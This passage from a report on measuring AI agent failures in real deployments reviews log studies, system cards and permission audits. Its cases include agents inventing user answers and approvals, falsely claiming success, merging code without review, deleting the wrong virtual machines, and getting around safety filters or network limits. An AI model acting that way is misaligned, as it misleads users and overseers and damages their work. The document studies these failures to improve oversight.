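### Approvals that nobody gave

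That study includes an episode only if the programmer objected, so it leaves out false reports that the programmer believed. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, avoided this limitation by comparing what agents told their users with the session logs. It examined 8,600 sessions from *SWE-chat* and from its own staff's work. The two studies therefore share some data, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

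Claude Opus 5 read each log and looked for claims that would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture when the agent had accurate information available. It classed a case as severe if the claim was blatant, such as an invented result, or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it.

Transluce found severe misrepresentation of success in 1.8% of sessions. Some agents claimed that a review had passed before it was complete, and some invented a person's approval. In one session, the agent was supposed to interview the user and save the answers in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions came back without an answer. The agent made up specific answers, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user replied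 that they were confused about where the answers had come from. If the user had not read the summary, later agents would have worked from the invented decisions. The file would have stayed empty if ordinary code had copied the answers from the user's own messages, as in Fei and colleagues' remedy for summaries.

Agents also merged changes into a project's main branch without authorisation. In one case, the project required an approving review before any merge, and no one had approved the change. The agent told the user only that the automated tests had passed and that it was merging, and the merge put the change into operation. Transluce counted such merges in a separate category. Almost half of the severe cases in that category came from a single user, so its rate may not apply to other programmers.

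Transluce's 1.8% is compatible with the other study's 18 false reports per 100 sessions because it includes only severe cases and counts each session once. In one milder case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" when it couldn't open the page containing the link. Transluce's researchers checked samples by hand and revised the judging model's instructions, but they don't give an accuracy figure like Tang and colleagues' 93%. They also found omissions harder to detect than false statements, so the judging model probably missed some.

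### What developers report about their own models

Companies that release AI models publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found. The 2026 cards include some results from real use, mostly by the companies' own staff. All of these figures are self-reported.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes past conversations that people had with an older model, has the new model write its own version of the last reply, and labels the results automatically. OpenAI tested the method on ChatGPT by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's real conversations. The simulated rates of forbidden content typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.2. The test covered text in chats, so it doesn't establish how accurately the method predicts what a coding agent will do.

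OpenAI also ran a simulation on coding tasks from its own employees. The types of misaligned behaviour it looked for include "overclaiming success", as Smyth and colleagues note. GPT-5.6 Sol's highest rate for any type was about 0.25% of tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI acknowledges that this model goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though it calls the absolute rates low.

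In one simulated case, a user had authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped running programs and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might have been lost. A check that compared the machines' names with those the user had authorised would have blocked the commands.

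Anthropic monitors its models in internal use. It reports that Claude Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to reach a service without legitimate access. The model made these attempts to finish the user's task, and they occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model outputs). Anthropic gives the same upper limit for unsanctioned actions in its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

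A session can contain many completions, so the rate per session may be much higher. Sessions in *SWE-chat* average about 59 tool calls. If Anthropic's sessions were similar and each call came from a separate completion, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that up to 0.6% of sessions were affected. The rate also includes only what the monitor recognised.

Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them. On one such measure, quoted from the Claude Fable 5 card by the agency Digital Applied (2026), Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rate as high as 65% suggests that the test was designed to tempt the model, so neither figure is likely to reflect everyday use. The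 improvement between models is more informative, but it doesn't extend to every kind of honesty. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a developer asked for this in standing instructions.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also says that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or use excessive access. OpenAI measured this in realistic test environments, not in customers' work.

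Monitoring real use is still worthwhile. According to *Section 4a*, a third party's summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 24-hour round of testing before internal release missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged later when Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the model. AI News reports that OpenAI has a similar system, which reviews tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs and flags problems within 30 minutes. However, an AI company's staff are unusual users and probably notice more mistakes than Ava would.

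### Audits of permissions

A useful audit of business assistants would compare the permissions each one holds with those it has used and those of the people it serves. The available evidence covers parts of this. *SkillScope* (2026) examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that give an agent a new ability. Its software looks for actions that exceed what a user's task needs and compares the original run with a replay. The researchers then manually reviewed a sample of 300 skills that the software had confirmed as having excessive privileges. This sample can reveal false alarms but not skills that the software wrongly passed. Like the Fudan researchers' scan of MCP servers, the study covers components that a company might install, not the access its assistants end up with.

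NordLayer, a security company, has described two cases from its monitoring product, AI Scout. It has an interest in making such monitoring seem necessary, and two cases don't show how often such incidents happen. In the first case, reported in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, an engineer asked a coding assistant to examine some proposed changes. The project's instructions directed it to a configuration file for an access token, but the file also held production passwords and a token for the personnel system. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. It needed only the access token, so the engineer's company could have limited the exposure by storing that token separately.

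In the second case, an assistant could not read a company's internal documentation through the company's official connection. An employee asked whether a new access token would give it another way in, and it did. The employee proposed the idea, although TechRadar presents this as an agent getting around the company's protections. If the token carried the employee's own rights, the employee may have been allowed to read those pages, with only the assistant restricted. Someone auditing only the official connection would have concluded that the assistant could not read the documentation.

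### Why the rates can't be compared

The figures below measure different things and are calculated from different totals, so a low rate in real use does not prove that the higher rates in experiments were exaggerated.

| What counts as a failure | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A false status report that the programmer objected to | all episodes with an objection | 22.6% |
| Severe misrepresentation of success | coding sessions | 1.8% |
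| GPT-5.6 Sol's most frequent type of misaligned behaviour | coding tasks from the developer's staff | 0.25% |
| Opus 5's attempts to pass restrictions or gain illegitimate access | monitored completions | under 0.01% |
| A false claim by a business agent | benchmark runs with a planted temptation | 12.4% |

The last row comes from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), which ran 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to add a note to a patient's support ticket and then tell the clinic that the patient's record is updated. Adding the note does not update the record, so an agent that obeys makes a false claim. Every task includes a problem of this kind, so the 290 false claims in 2,337 runs show how models respond to such situations, not how often they arise in everyday use. Even within one experiment, the rate depends on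 which runs are counted. Advani's false successes, for example, were a far smaller share of all runs than of failed runs.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher reports that he often saw agents oversell their results. He gives them unusually hard, long tasks whose results aren't easy to check, so he expects the problem to be more common and more visible in his work than in typical use.

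Benchmarks can also detect failures that nobody noticed, because the researchers know what the final state should be. In ordinary use, a customer who never receives a refund may not complain, and a log that ends with a confident message may not show the error.

In shared software, a more basic problem is that the user may benefit from the failure. A programmer who works alone usually gives the instructions and also owns the project, so is likely to be annoyed when an agent exceeds its authority. If an assistant adds Ben to the refund group, Ben gets his forty refunds cleared and has no reason to object. Ava and the administrator aren't in the conversation. A study that searched Ben's sessions for objections would find none, so applying the coding studies' method to a business assistant would miss some of the worst failures.

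### What a shared product would have to log

Measuring how assistants behave in multi-user software requires records from several systems. The payment service's log isn't enough, even when the assistant uses a proper token. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a service can't distinguish one action taken with a token from any other that the token's scope permits. A £40 refund that Ava requested could look identical in the log to one that a stranger's email prompted.

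The conversation alone isn't enough to establish what happened either. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent in real use that installed 107 software components without authorisation. Its message, "with your approval, I will proceed", looks like a request for consent when read on its own. Comparing the message with the command log shows that the agent ran the first command in the same turn, before anyone could have approved it.

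A shared product would need at least the following for each tool call, written by ordinary code and joined by a common identifier.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The requester's user ID and everyone who can read the reply | whether the assistant disclosed something to the wrong person |
| The authors of all the text the model had read | who may have influenced the action |
| The exact call, and whether the permission check allowed it | what the assistant attempted, including blocked calls |
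| Permissions and approvals in force at that moment | whether the action was authorised at the time |
| The assistant's reply | what it claimed |
| The event's state in the system of record, then and later | whether the claim was true |

In group conversations, it matters who can read an assistant's answers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salaries because the finance chief can, and it may reveal them to colleagues who can't. OAuth was designed for a program that acts for one person, and the paper notes that agents lack a standard way to stay within the permissions that everyone in a channel shares. If the log names only the finance chief, these answers all look authorised.

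With such records, a company could calculate two rates directly:

Escalation rate = executed calls that a person who influenced them wasn't permitted to make ÷ all executed calls

False success rate = claims of completed actions that the system of record contradicts ÷ all claims of completed actions

The rate under the strict definition would include the refund for which a customer's email supplied the order number, so the company should also report the rate based on the requester's permissions alone. The difference between the two would show how much ordinary work the strict definition counts as escalation. The company should count blocked calls separately, because they measure what the model attempts, not what gets past the software. Some blocked calls will be wrongful refusals, which the company could look for by checking whether someone with permission soon did the same thing by hand.

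Software can calculate most of this for every call. It can't determine whether Ava wanted a refund that she was permitted to make, so people would have to read a random sample of sessions. If they check n calls and find no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 calls, they would need to check about 30,000 calls without finding a failure. If a pilot of a few hundred calls had no failures, the true rate could still be 1%.
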